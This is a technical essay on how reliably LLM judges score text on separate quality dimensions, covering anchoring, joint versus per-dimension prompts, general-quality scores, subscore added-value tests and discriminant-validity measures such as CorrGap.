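P(s₁, …, s_k | x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · P(s_k | x, s₁, …, s_{k−1})

When an LLM lists its scores one after another, the first depends only on the text and the prompt, but each later score can also depend on all the earlier ones, whether or not they are relevant. X-Eval instead selects one related dimension to help score another.

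Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later judgements towards it. They had GPT-4 score SummEval summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one output. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human ratings. A correlation that high means one score accounts for about 96% of the variance in the other, so GPT-4's consistency score added almost no information to its coherence score.

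The comparison is less clear evidence of anchoring than it looks. Nearly all human consistency ratings in SummEval are close to the maximum, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. GPT-4 might also have given similar scores in separate calls, if it based both on a general impression of the summary. To test this, we would need the correlation between scores from separate calls, which Stureborg and colleagues do not report alongside the 0.979.

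Their second experiment gives stronger evidence of a causal effect. They moved coherence to different positions in the list and measured how well GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed with the experts'. Kendall's τ was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 last. The text and the definition stayed the same, so the position probably caused the decline, but the experiment covers only one dimension and one model from 2023.

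A random score gives a cleaner test because it cannot reflect the quality of the text. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses random scores to test judges on texts that go through several rounds of revision. One prompt includes a random score between 0 and 3.99, presented as an earlier judge's verdict. Another mentions the revision but gives no score, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of knowing the text was revised. The study concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence, but it examines repeated scores for successive drafts, not scores on different dimensions.

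Position effects also occur in newer models. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight judges, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, on SummEval and on HANNA, a collection of stories with ratings on six dimensions. They varied the order of the dimensions in the prompt so that each dimension appeared equally often in every position. The order significantly affected the scores.

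Such a shift affects a judge's correlation with human judgements only if it varies from text to text, as it would if a low fluency score lowered the coherence score that followed. Even a uniform shift matters when comparing scores from prompts with different orders.

### One call or one call per dimension

When a judge scores each dimension in a separate call, its earlier scores can't influence later ones because it never sees them. But the separate scores may not agree better with human judgements, since seeing the whole rubric may help the judge distinguish the dimensions.

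Using three models, Li and Chaturvedi compared scoring each dimension in a separate call with scoring all dimensions in one joint call. With both methods, the judge wrote an analysis before giving a score, and the joint prompt also included an instruction to evaluate each dimension independently. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ over the dimensions of each dataset, first for separate calls and then for the joint call. One of the datasets, OpinSummEval, consists of summaries of customer reviews.

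| Model | SummEval | Topical-Chat | HANNA | OpinSummEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.461 → 0.414 | 0.533 → 0.535 | 0.346 → 0.372 | 0.320 → 0.334 | 0.415 → 0.414 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.441 → 0.430 | 0.511 → 0.476 | 0.287 → 0.323 | 0.376 → 0.357 | 0.404 → 0.396 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.418 → 0.422 | 0.491 → 0.520 | 0.343 → 0.341 | 0.376 → 0.354 | 0.407 → 0.409 |

The joint call did better in six of the twelve cases and worse in the other six. The means over all four datasets differ by less than 0.01 for every model, but some changes on individual datasets were much larger. Llama, for example, lost 0.047 on SummEval and gained 0.026 on HANNA. Li and Chaturvedi report the joint results only by dataset, so it is unclear whether Llama's loss on SummEval affected all four dimensions or was concentrated in one.

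Separate calls did not reliably make the judges less sensitive to other dimensions either. Li and Chaturvedi measured this sensitivity with CorrGap, on which the joint call was clearly worse than separate calls for Qwen, slightly worse for Llama and slightly better for Gemma.

Scores on one dimension can influence another partly because a judge considers dimensions it wasn't asked to rate. When Llama was asked to rate only the relevance of a summary, its analysis also described the text as "somewhat disjointed", which is a matter of coherence. Li and Chaturvedi had each model delete such remarks from its analyses and then score the texts again. Llama deleted remarks from 56% of its analyses, Qwen from 65% and Gemma from 84%. The editing reduced the influence of other dimensions but hardly changed agreement with people. The mean τ rose by 0.005 for Llama and fell by 0.001 for Gemma and 0.003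 for Qwen. With Llama, editing the SummEval analyses took about 120 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the original scoring.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a larger comparison, which Rao and Callison-Burch ran in September 2026. They tested three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine text datasets, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The single call was more accurate in 13 of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset, less accurate in 11 and equally accurate in 3.

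Only two of these differences remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Both were on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English, where the single call raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and Gemini's by 6.1. On the other eight datasets combined, the single call made no significant difference for any of the three judges.

Luna's gain on ELLIPSE did not extend to every trait. The figures below are the percentages of essays for which Luna's level exactly matched the human label.

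| Trait | One call per criterion | Whole rubric in one call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 44.6 | 32.6 | −12.0 |
| Syntax | 13.2 | 30.6 | +17.4 |
| Vocabulary | 12.0 | 26.0 | +14.0 |
| Phraseology | 7.8 | 19.4 | +11.6 |

A teacher who relied on the overall figure would switch to the single call and get less accurate scores for cohesion, which Luna had scored most accurately of the four traits.

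These percentages partly reflect how harsh Luna is, which would not affect a correlation. Luna scored the essays 1.28 levels too low on average with separate calls and 1.05 levels too low with a single call. A less harsh judge will match more human labels even if it is no better at telling strong essays from weak ones. The pattern would also make sense if reading all the criteria together drew Luna's scores towards one another, raising those that were far too low and lowering those for cohesion. Checking this would require the average score for each trait under both methods.

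Scoring the criteria together in a single call can make the same judge less accurate on different data. Luna's accuracy fell by 5.3 points on LFQA, a set of answers to questions from an online forum. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by a weighted κ and averaged over the criteria, fell from 0.51 to 0.39.

Part of the difference between the two methods is ordinary variation between runs. Luna changed 24.3% of its verdicts when Rao and Callison-Burch switched from separate calls to a single one, but it changed 13.8% when they repeated identical single calls on a sample of the texts. The figures were 11.6% and 7.4% for Gemini, and 22.6% and 12.1% for DeepSeek. The two main runs were also eight days apart, so an unannounced update to a model could have contributed.

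Using separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Much of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations for each criterion, which a judge has to write under either method.

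## How a single general-quality score can agree with ratings on every dimension

A judge could give a chatbot conversation a single overall score of 7 out of 10 and report that score for coherence, informativeness and likability, without assessing each one separately. Its scores can still correlate well with human ratings on all three, because conversations that people rate highly on one quality tend to get high ratings on the others. They can even correlate better with human ratings of one quality than the scores of a judge built for that quality.

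### The square-root rule

Suppose that every pair of dimensions has the same correlation, h, in the human ratings. A simple model splits each rating into general quality, g, which all dimensions share, and a part uⱼ that is specific to dimension j. Let g and all the uⱼ have mean 0 and variance 1, with no correlation between any of them. The rating on dimension j is

yⱼ = √h · g + √(1 − h) · uⱼ

Its variance is h + (1 − h) = 1. Two ratings yᵢ and yⱼ have only g in common, so their correlation is √h · √h = h, as required. A judge that reports g exactly therefore has the same correlation with every dimension:

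corr(g, yⱼ) = √h

This is 0.6 if h is 0.36, and about 0.89 if h is 0.8. The judge correlates more strongly with each rating than the ratings do with one another, because each rating has a specific part that adds noise when the rating is used to predict another, and g has no such part.

This judge correlates better with human ratings on a dimension than any specialist whose correlation on that dimension is below √h. For example, if h = 0.36, the general judge correlates at 0.60 with human ratings of both coherence and informativeness. Suppose two specialists, one for each dimension, have scores that equal the human ratings plus random noise and correlate with them at only 0.55. The difference between the two specialists' scores still correlates at 0.47 with the difference between the human ratings, so it gives some idea of which quality a text is stronger on. The general judge can't show this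 because it always gives a text the same score on both dimensions.

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants graded 210 reports by three AI research agents on five criteria. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.60. If every pair had that mean correlation, a perfect judge of general quality would have a correlation of 0.77 with the consultants' grades on each criterion.

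### What the rule assumes

Real dimensions don't all correlate equally with each other, so a more flexible version of the model gives each dimension j its own correlation λⱼ with general quality. Dimensions i and j then correlate at λᵢλⱼ, and the general judge correlates at λⱼ with ratings on dimension j. For example, if the three pairs among three dimensions correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the judge's correlations with the dimensions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Even this version fails if some dimensions share something beyond general quality, as coherence and understanding of the user probably do.

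The rule also assumes that the judge measures g exactly. If its score has a correlation of only a with g, and its errors are random, its correlation with each dimension falls to a√h. With a = 0.7 and h = 0.8, that is 0.63, which a good specialist could beat.

A single number can correlate with every dimension at more than √h. The sum of the human ratings does so because it includes a little of each dimension's specific part. With four dimensions and h = 0.36, the sum correlates at 0.72 with each, while √h is 0.6.

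The source of h doesn't affect the arithmetic. Good writers may produce texts that are good in several ways, or raters may let one impression colour all their ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, warns that a high raw correlation between traits is not in itself evidence of halo, because it mostly reflects real ability that the traits share. (On two sets of essays, none of the LLM judges in the audit showed more halo than the more halo-prone of two human raters, so current judges need not resemble the one imagined here.)

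### FineD-Eval on three datasets

FineD-Eval (2022) comes close to the thought experiment. Its single score averages the scores of three specialist metrics, one each for coherence, likability and topic depth.

Zhang and colleagues built the training data from conversations between people, without human ratings. For coherence, the bad examples had their turns shuffled or contained answers that did not fit the questions. For likability, they had speakers who contradicted each other or few turns with positive emotion. For topic depth, they had turns that largely implied one another, as in a long exchange of goodbyes. Each specialist saw a good and a bad conversation and learned to score the good one higher. With scores s₊ and s₋, the loss is

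max(0, 0.1 − (s₊ − s₋))

so training stops pushing once the gap reaches 0.1.

The choice of dimensions already favoured general quality. In FED, the correlations between human ratings on different dimensions range from 0.38 to 0.88, and Zhang and colleagues considered only dimensions whose ratings correlated above 0.75 with the overall impression.

They tested the result on FED and two larger datasets. DSTC9 has 2,200 conversations with ten chatbots from a research competition, and Persona-Eval has 3,316 conversations, most of them with 28 versions of a chatbot. The table gives Spearman correlations, each averaged over ten trained copies. Persona-Eval has no coherence rating, so the table instead uses its rating for "listening", or how much the chatbot seemed to pay attention.

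| Human rating | Coherence specialist | Average of three specialists | Jointly trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, coherence | 0.529 | 0.583 | 0.577 |
| FED, mean of 8 ratings | 0.462 | 0.603 | 0.618 |
| DSTC9, coherence | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
| DSTC9, mean of 8 ratings | 0.190 | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| Persona-Eval, listening | 0.297 | 0.225 | 0.206 |
| Persona-Eval, mean of 7 ratings | 0.223 | 0.202 | 0.190 |

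On FED, the average beat all three specialists on their own dimensions. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.648 against 0.522 for likability and 0.612 against 0.565 for topic depth. It also correlated at 0.479 with consistency, 0.455 with inquisitiveness and 0.512 with error recovery, none of which any specialist had learned. One would expect these results from a score that mostly tracks general quality.

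On DSTC9, the jointly trained version had a higher mean than the coherence specialist but was worse on coherence. The middle column, which averages separate models without joint training, helps show where this loss came from. Averaging lowered the coherence result by 0.003, and joint training lowered it by another 0.007. Both drops are small, and the table doesn't show whether the coherence part of the joint model got worse, since only the average of its three outputs was tested.

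On Persona-Eval, the coherence specialist had the highest mean of the three. It beat the average of the specialists on five of the seven dimensions and the jointly trained version on six.

### Why the three results differ

Averaging cancels some of the specialists' random errors, but it also gives two-thirds of the weight to models trained for something else. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the three specialists' correlations with one human rating, and c the correlation between any two specialists' scores. If all scores have the same spread, the average correlates with the rating at

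R = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / √(3 + 6c)

The average therefore beats the first specialist only if r₂ + r₃ exceeds r₁(√(3 + 6c) − 1). The published results imply that c is roughly 0.25, so r₂ + r₃ must exceed about 1.12r₁.

| Human rating | Coherence specialist (r₁) | Other two combined (r₂ + r₃) | Needed for the average to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, coherence | 0.529 | 0.662 | 0.593 |
| DSTC9, coherence | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.247 |
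| Persona-Eval, listening | 0.297 | 0.175 | 0.333 |
| Persona-Eval, interestingness | 0.177 | 0.231 | 0.198 |

The other two specialists contribute well over the threshold on FED, almost exactly the threshold on DSTC9, and far less than the threshold on listening. With the same multiplier, the rule correctly identifies interestingness and enjoyment as the two Persona-Eval dimensions on which the average won.

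So the three outcomes depend mainly on how strongly the likability and topic-depth specialists' scores correlated with the ratings, and outside FED those correlations were weak. On DSTC9, the coherence specialist outperformed both on their own dimensions, with correlations of 0.208 to 0.162 on likability and 0.176 to 0.128 on topic depth. Leaving out the weaker topic-depth specialist and averaging only the other two gave a correlation of 0.233 on coherence, higher than the coherence specialist alone or the average of all three.

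Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons for these results. They think most Persona-Eval dimensions mainly concern coherence, so the other specialists add irrelevant scores. They also consider the human ratings less reliable, because agreement between raters was only about 0.57 on DSTC9 and each Persona-Eval conversation had a single rater. Such ratings may lean towards features associated with coherence. DSTC9 conversations are also long, so the models may have seen only part of them.

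From FED to DSTC9, the coherence specialist's correlation on its own dimension fell to 42% of its FED value, and the topic-depth specialist's fell to 23%. Random disagreement between raters can't explain much of this drop, because it lowers every judge's correlation by about the same factor. Even if 0.56 were the reliability of the averaged ratings, that factor would be √0.56, which would leave about 75% of the correlation. Conversation length doesn't explain the Persona-Eval result either, because those conversations average about 90 words, compared with about 115 in FED.

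A lean towards coherence fits the results better. If a rater's general impression depends mostly on whether the chatbot makes sense, a judge that specialises in coherence is also the best available judge of general quality. But FED is the only dataset in which Zhang and colleagues analysed how human ratings on different dimensions correlate, so this remains a guess for the other two.

### Is a general score good enough?

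If dimensions move together and the general score correlates better with each of them than any specialist does, there is a strong argument that specialists are unnecessary for ranking ordinary texts. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, had Pearson correlations on FED of 0.76 for coherence and 0.62 for informativeness. An exact judge of general quality would correlate better with both dimensions wherever h is above 0.58.

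The same study supports averaging as a way to measure overall quality. It compared the average of an LLM's dimension scores with the score the LLM gave when asked directly about overall quality. The average agreed better with the reference ratings in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered six models on single replies and whole conversations. Two of the models that gained most from averaging had given more varied scores across dimensions. This fits the formula above, in which more of the errors cancel when c is lower.

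Exam designers face the same choice when they decide whether to report separate scores for subjects such as maths and science. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, recommend a test of whether a subscore adds value. It must correlate more strongly than the total score does with the true subscore, which is the score a person would get without measurement error. In one survey, 16 of 25 exams had no subscore that added value.

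Sinharay and colleagues divided the maths and science questions from an exam for future primary-school teachers into three short forms of similar difficulty, each with ten questions on each subject. People's science scores on the first form correlated at 0.42 with their science scores on the second, but at 0.50 with their total scores on the second. Adding the ten maths questions therefore improved the prediction of a science score, because ten science questions alone were too noisy.

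Feinberg and Wainer (2014) explain in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* that a subscore must be both reliable and distinct to predict its own true score better than the total does. In their example, a medical exam has two subscores with the same reliability, 0.73. One correlates 0.97 with the rest of the exam after correction for measurement error, and it predicts its true score clearly worse than the total does. The other correlates 0.84 and does about as well as the total.

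But this doesn't justify reporting the total several times under different names. Professional standards for testing require evidence that separately reported scores are distinct, and subscores without added value should be left out. By that standard, a judge of general quality should report one number and call it overall quality. If it labels the same number "coherence" and "informativeness", users will mistakenly think they know which one to improve.

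A score for a specific dimension can still add information about that dimension when the general score predicts it better. On the full teachers' exam, the science score accounted for 72% of the variance in true science scores and the total score for 79%, but a weighted combination of the two accounted for 83%.

### Texts whose qualities diverge

A correlation averages over all texts, including the many on which the dimensions agree. The general judge does much worse on the rest. If g and the specific parts are normally distributed, two dimensions disagree about which of two random texts is better with probability arccos(h)/π. When they disagree, the judge still prefers the same text on both dimensions, so it is right about one and wrong about the other.

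| Correlation between dimensions (h) | Judge's correlation with each (√h) | Pairs where the dimensions disagree | Correct verdicts where they agree | Correct verdicts where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 38% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 20% | 94% | 50% |

Even at h = 0.8, the judge does no better than chance on a fifth of all pairs, and these are the pairs for which separate ratings are most useful.

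In one FED conversation, the chatbot says it eats only kebabs because their meat powers its machinery. When the user asks what makes them special, it replies, "That's just the way it is." On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the conversation 0.8 for coherence, 0.3 for likability and 0.2 for topic depth. FineD-Eval's specialists scored it 0.61, 0.19 and 0.06, which matches the pattern well. Zhang and colleagues present the example as evidence that their judge is easy to interpret. But the correlations they report for FineD-Eval use the average of the three scores, which is 0.29 here. The correlations therefore support using the average, whereas the example supports using the separate scores.

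Dimensions also diverge when researchers deliberately damage one quality of a text. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.57 with human ratings of informativeness on FED. But when the researchers removed content from FED conversations, its informativeness score fell by more than their threshold in only 4% of cases. When they shuffled the turns, its coherence score fell by more than the same threshold in 54% of cases. ChatGPT may have lowered its informativeness score by less than the threshold in other cases, so 4% is the minimum share in which it responded to the missing content. Still, the response was weaker than a correlation of 0.57 would suggest.

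Asthana and colleagues graded research reports that no one had deliberately damaged, and scores on different criteria still diverged. The two least correlated criteria were format and data integrity, which covers whether facts and citations are accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 received a zero for data integrity on 22 of 70 tasks but a zero for format on only 11, so at least 11 reports had seriously flawed data in a layout that earned some credit. A manager who receives such a report needs to see the data-integrity score separately.

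### Systems that trade one quality for another

Developers often use judges to compare two versions of a system. A change that raises informativeness and lowers coherence by the same amount leaves general quality unchanged, so the general judge's scores on both dimensions stay the same. If informativeness rises more than coherence falls, both scores go up.

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), which reports the experiments behind Persona-Eval, describes a chatbot that was made more specific by raising the chance that it would choose rare words. People found the more specific version more interesting, more engaging and a better listener, but less fluent and more likely to say things that made no sense. In a direct comparison, they chose it as the more interesting chatbot 75.5% of the time. Checking a change like this for side effects requires scores that can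 rise for one quality while falling for another.

Translation has a similar conflict between accuracy and fluency, which a dataset-wide correlation can hide. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found that human ratings of the two correlated at 0.39 across a large set of machine translations. Among translations of the same sentence, however, the correlation was negative for most sentences. Three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book" had these scores out of 25:

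| Version | Accuracy | Fluency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.0 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
| Second | 24.3 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| Third | 25.0 | 23.0 | 48.0 |

The most fluent version and the most accurate one have the same sum. A lawyer would probably want the third version and a novelist the first, but a judge that reported only the sum could not help either of them choose.

Lim and colleagues explain the conflict with probabilities. Let x be the source sentence and y a translation. By Bayes' rule,

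log p(y | x) = log p(x | y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The first term on the right measures how well the translation preserves the source, and the second measures how natural it is in the new language. The last term is the same for every translation of x. If a translator considers only candidates that are about equally good overall, the left side is nearly constant, so a more accurate candidate must be less fluent. A general-quality judge therefore helps least when the candidates are all good.

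The same may happen to whole systems as they improve. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) prove that the best accuracy a translation system can reach never rises as the minimum required naturalness of its output rises. A system below this limit can improve on both, but near it, a gain in one generally means some loss in the other. In human ratings from a 2024 translation contest, accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems but tended to move in opposite directions among the best. One system, which its developers had tuned to an automatic metric, had the best automatic scores and strong accuracy, but it was less fluent, and people preferred other systems.

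The proof depends on defining naturalness as the similarity between a system's whole output and ordinary text in the target language. Although it doesn't establish that coherence and informativeness must conflict in summaries or conversations, it gives a reason not to assume that h stays the same when systems change. If the correlation between two dimensions falls from 0.5 among older systems to −0.2 among newer ones, the highest correlation a single score can have with both falls from 0.87 to 0.63. A developer who validated a general-quality judge on the older systems would have to measure its agreement again on the newer ones.

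## Testing whether a judge tells the dimensions apart

A single score for general quality can correlate well with human ratings on every dimension, so a high correlation on coherence doesn't show that a judge assesses coherence in particular. To show that, researchers need evidence that scores for different dimensions measure different things, which is called discriminant validity. They have looked for it by comparing correlations across dimensions, damaging one quality of a text at a time, and checking how judges score texts that are strong on some dimensions and weak on others. Another method, from educational testing, needs only a table of correlations.

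### Correlations across dimensions

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For text judges, the traits are the quality dimensions and the two methods are the judge and the human raters. If a judge separates the dimensions, three things should hold:

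- Its fluency score agrees better with human fluency ratings than with human ratings of anything else, and none of its other scores predicts human fluency better.
- Its fluency score agrees better with human fluency ratings than with its own coherence score.
- Its scores on different dimensions correlate with each other in roughly the same pattern as the human ratings do.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made such a table of Pearson correlations for GPT-3.5 on SummEval in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, which predates their benchmark of inserted errors. The model scored one dimension at a time and wrote an analysis before each score.

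| GPT-3.5's score for | Human fluency | Human coherence | Human relevance | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | **0.41** | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Coherence | 0.30 | **0.58** | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.47 | **0.50** | 0.46 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | **0.57** |

GPT-3.5's fluency score is a better measure of coherence than of fluency, and it measures coherence about as well as its coherence score does. GPT-3.5's relevance and consistency scores both predict human fluency ratings better than its fluency score does.

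Some correlation across dimensions is expected, because the human ratings of fluency and coherence correlate at 0.38. If the judge's fluency score reflected only rated fluency plus unrelated errors, it would correlate with human coherence ratings at 0.41 × 0.38, or about 0.16. Noise in the human fluency ratings would raise this figure, because it makes the judge's measured agreement on fluency lower than its real agreement. But noise would have to make up about three-quarters of the variance in those ratings to explain the observed 0.59.

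GPT-3.5's own fluency and coherence scores correlate at 0.80. Over all six pairs of dimensions, its scores correlate at 0.68 on average, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. This comparison can mislead because the two sets of scores are not equally reliable. Random errors lower a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

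If two qualities truly correlate at 0.6, ratings with a reliability of 0.6 will correlate at 0.36, while scores with a reliability of 0.95 will correlate at 0.57. Hu and colleagues averaged twenty samples for each of GPT-3.5's scores, which removes much of the random error, whereas SummEval has only three expert ratings per summary. Part of the difference between 0.68 and 0.44 could therefore arise even if the judge doesn't confuse the dimensions at all.

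The same problem affects the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed better with people, with a mean per-dimension correlation of 0.63 against 0.52, but its scores on different dimensions also correlated more strongly with one another (0.75 on average). Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 seems to confuse the dimensions more severely, but its correlations with human ratings suggest the opposite. GPT-4's correlation with human ratings of the same dimension is on average 0.13 higher than its correlation with human ratings of other dimensions. The difference is 0.08 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.01 for Prometheus, an open model trained as a judge.

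### The subscore test

The test for exam subscores described in the previous section has a formal version, which Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, based on mean squared errors. Let T be the true score on one dimension and T̂ the best linear prediction of it from some observed score. The proportional reduction in mean squared error is

PRMSE = 1 − E[(T − T̂)²] / var(T)

The PRMSE is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one, and it equals the squared correlation between the observed score and T. For an exam subscore, this is its reliability. Sinharay (2019) states the rule that a subscore has added value if its reliability is larger than the PRMSE of the total score.

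For a text judge, T can stand for the average coherence rating that a very large group of raters would give. We can't observe T, but if the human ratings y are T plus random errors, then for any judge's score S

corr(S, T) = corr(S, y) / √(reliability of y)

The denominator is the same for the judge's coherence score and its total, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The coherence score improves on the total if it correlates better with the human coherence ratings.

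The total's correlations follow from the tables of Hu and colleagues. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the judge's score on dimension i and human ratings on dimension j, and P is the sum of the correlations between all pairs of the judge's k scores, then the total of the standardised scores has the correlation

corr(total, yⱼ) = (r₁ⱼ + r₂ⱼ + … + r_kⱼ) / √(k + 2P)

The results for the two GPT models are:

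| Human rating | GPT-3.5's own score | GPT-3.5's total | GPT-4's own score | GPT-4's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Consistency | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Of GPT-3.5's four scores, only consistency passes. For ranking summaries by fluency, coherence or relevance, its total works better than the separate score. All four of GPT-4's scores pass, although fluency and relevance pass only narrowly. GPT-4's separate scores are therefore worth reporting, even though they resemble each other more than GPT-3.5's do.

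Margins of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's rule relies on estimates from a sample but ignores how much they would vary between samples. Sinharay shows how to apply standard significance tests instead.

Whether a score passes also depends on what else is in the total. If GPT-3.5 had scored three more dimensions at random, its total would correlate less well with everything, and its coherence and relevance scores would pass without being any better. A score that fails may still be useful when combined with the total, as the science score was on the teachers' exam.

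Researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, used this comparison for LLM judges, though some use PRMSE to assess a grader's score by itself. The reliability of the human ratings then no longer cancels out. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which applies PRMSE to AI graders of school assessments, notes that the calculation therefore requires more than one human score per answer.

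### Damaging one quality at a time

Correlations can't show what causes a score to change, but an experiment can. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and made 18 altered versions of each, with each alteration meant to damage one quality. A judge then scored the original and altered texts from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. If the judge tells the qualities apart, the score for the damaged quality should fall, along with scores for any broader quality that includes it, and the others should stay the same.

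The table gives the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores for four of the alterations. Bold figures mark the scores that should have fallen.

| Alteration | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | No contradiction of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | **3.65** | **3.27** | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | **0.11** | 0.05 |
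| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | **2.52** | **3.68** |

GPT-3.5 fails in two opposite ways. It hardly changes its scores when sentences are in the wrong order, even for coherence. But when a summary of a chat about tablets says that Apple is the best brand, although the speaker advised against Apple, it lowers every score, including grammar. Across the 18 alterations, the average falls in its coherence and overall quality scores correlate at 0.99.

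Better definitions didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of describing each quality, from little more than its name to a full five-level rubric, and the results correlated at 0.97 or more. GPT-3.5 penalised contradictions and bad grammar even when the prompt named no quality at all, so it seems to do this by default. Telling the models to consider only the given quality led to slight, unstable improvements.

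GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. This supports Hu and colleagues' view that GPT-4 confuses the dimensions more, at least for grammatical errors and contradictions.

The alterations differ in severity, which makes the results hard to compare. In the summary about tablets, the deleted sentence mentioned only that one speaker would call the other after work, so a small drop in the informativeness score may be right. The originals also scored close to 5, so the experiment shows little about how the judge separates qualities in mediocre texts.

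An alteration can also damage dimensions other than the one it targets. Hu and colleagues had forty annotators check for this, and with detailed definitions the annotators' judgements matched the intended effects in 94% of cases. But the check covered only four of the 1,000 texts. GPT-4 also wrote most of the alterations and many of the originals, so it is an awkward choice as a judge.

### Texts whose qualities diverge

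CorrGap, the measure that Li and Chaturvedi introduced, needs no altered texts. It uses the fact that if a judge's coherence score depends partly on fluency, the score will be most inaccurate for texts that are coherent but clumsy, or fluent but incoherent. For coherence, the procedure is:

1. Convert every human rating to a percentile among all the texts, so that dimensions with different ranges become comparable.
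2. For each text, find the difference between its coherence percentile and the average of its percentiles on the other dimensions, ignoring the sign.
3. Among the texts with the same human coherence rating, put the half with the larger differences in a diverging group and the rest in an agreeing group.
4. Calculate the judge's correlation with the human coherence ratings in each group. CorrGap is the size of the difference between the two correlations.

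Suppose four summaries all have a coherence rating of 3, which puts them at the 40th percentile, and their average percentiles on the other dimensions are 35, 45, 80 and 10. These averages differ from the coherence percentile by 5, 5, 40 and 30, so the last two summaries go into the diverging group. A judge that relies on general impressions will probably score the third summary too high for coherence and the fourth too low.

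Splitting the texts within each coherence rating gives both groups nearly the same spread of those ratings. Without this step, one group might contain mostly texts with middling ratings, which alone would lower its correlation.

To validate CorrGap, Li and Chaturvedi applied it to FactScore, which breaks a summary into small claims and reports the share that the source supports, so style can have little influence on the result. With three models, FactScore's gap for consistency was between 0.05 and 0.06, which was not significant. When the same models wrote an analysis and then scored consistency directly, the gap was between 0.12 and 0.22 and was significant each time.

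They then tested ten models, most of them with three scoring methods, on SummEval, Topical-Chat, HANNA and OpinSummEval. Every combination of model and method had significant gaps on some dimensions, and in each of these gaps the correlation was lower for the diverging group. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote an analysis first, its mean τ on SummEval was about 0.60 for the agreeing summaries and 0.30 for the diverging ones. On SummEval, gaps were larger for fluency and coherence than for consistency and relevance.

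A model that agrees better with people doesn't necessarily have a smaller gap. In seven of the ten comparisons the results allow between a smaller and a larger model from the same family using the same method, the larger model had a higher mean τ. In three of those seven, its gap was also larger. With the analysis-first method, for example, the mean τ rose from 0.271 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.415 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the mean gap rose from 0.166 to 0.183.

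This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge with low correlations has little room for a gap between them. A judge that scored at random would have a correlation near zero in both groups, and so almost no gap. As a share of the mean τ, the gap fell from 61% for the smaller Llama model to 44% for the larger one.

CorrGap is also never negative, so chance differences between the groups push it up. On OpinSummEval, which has only 140 texts, some judges had mean gaps of 0.12 or 0.13 without a significant gap on any dimension. The significance test may be too lenient. Li and Chaturvedi ran it on artificial scores in which other dimensions had no influence. The p-values should have averaged about 50%, but they averaged 24%.

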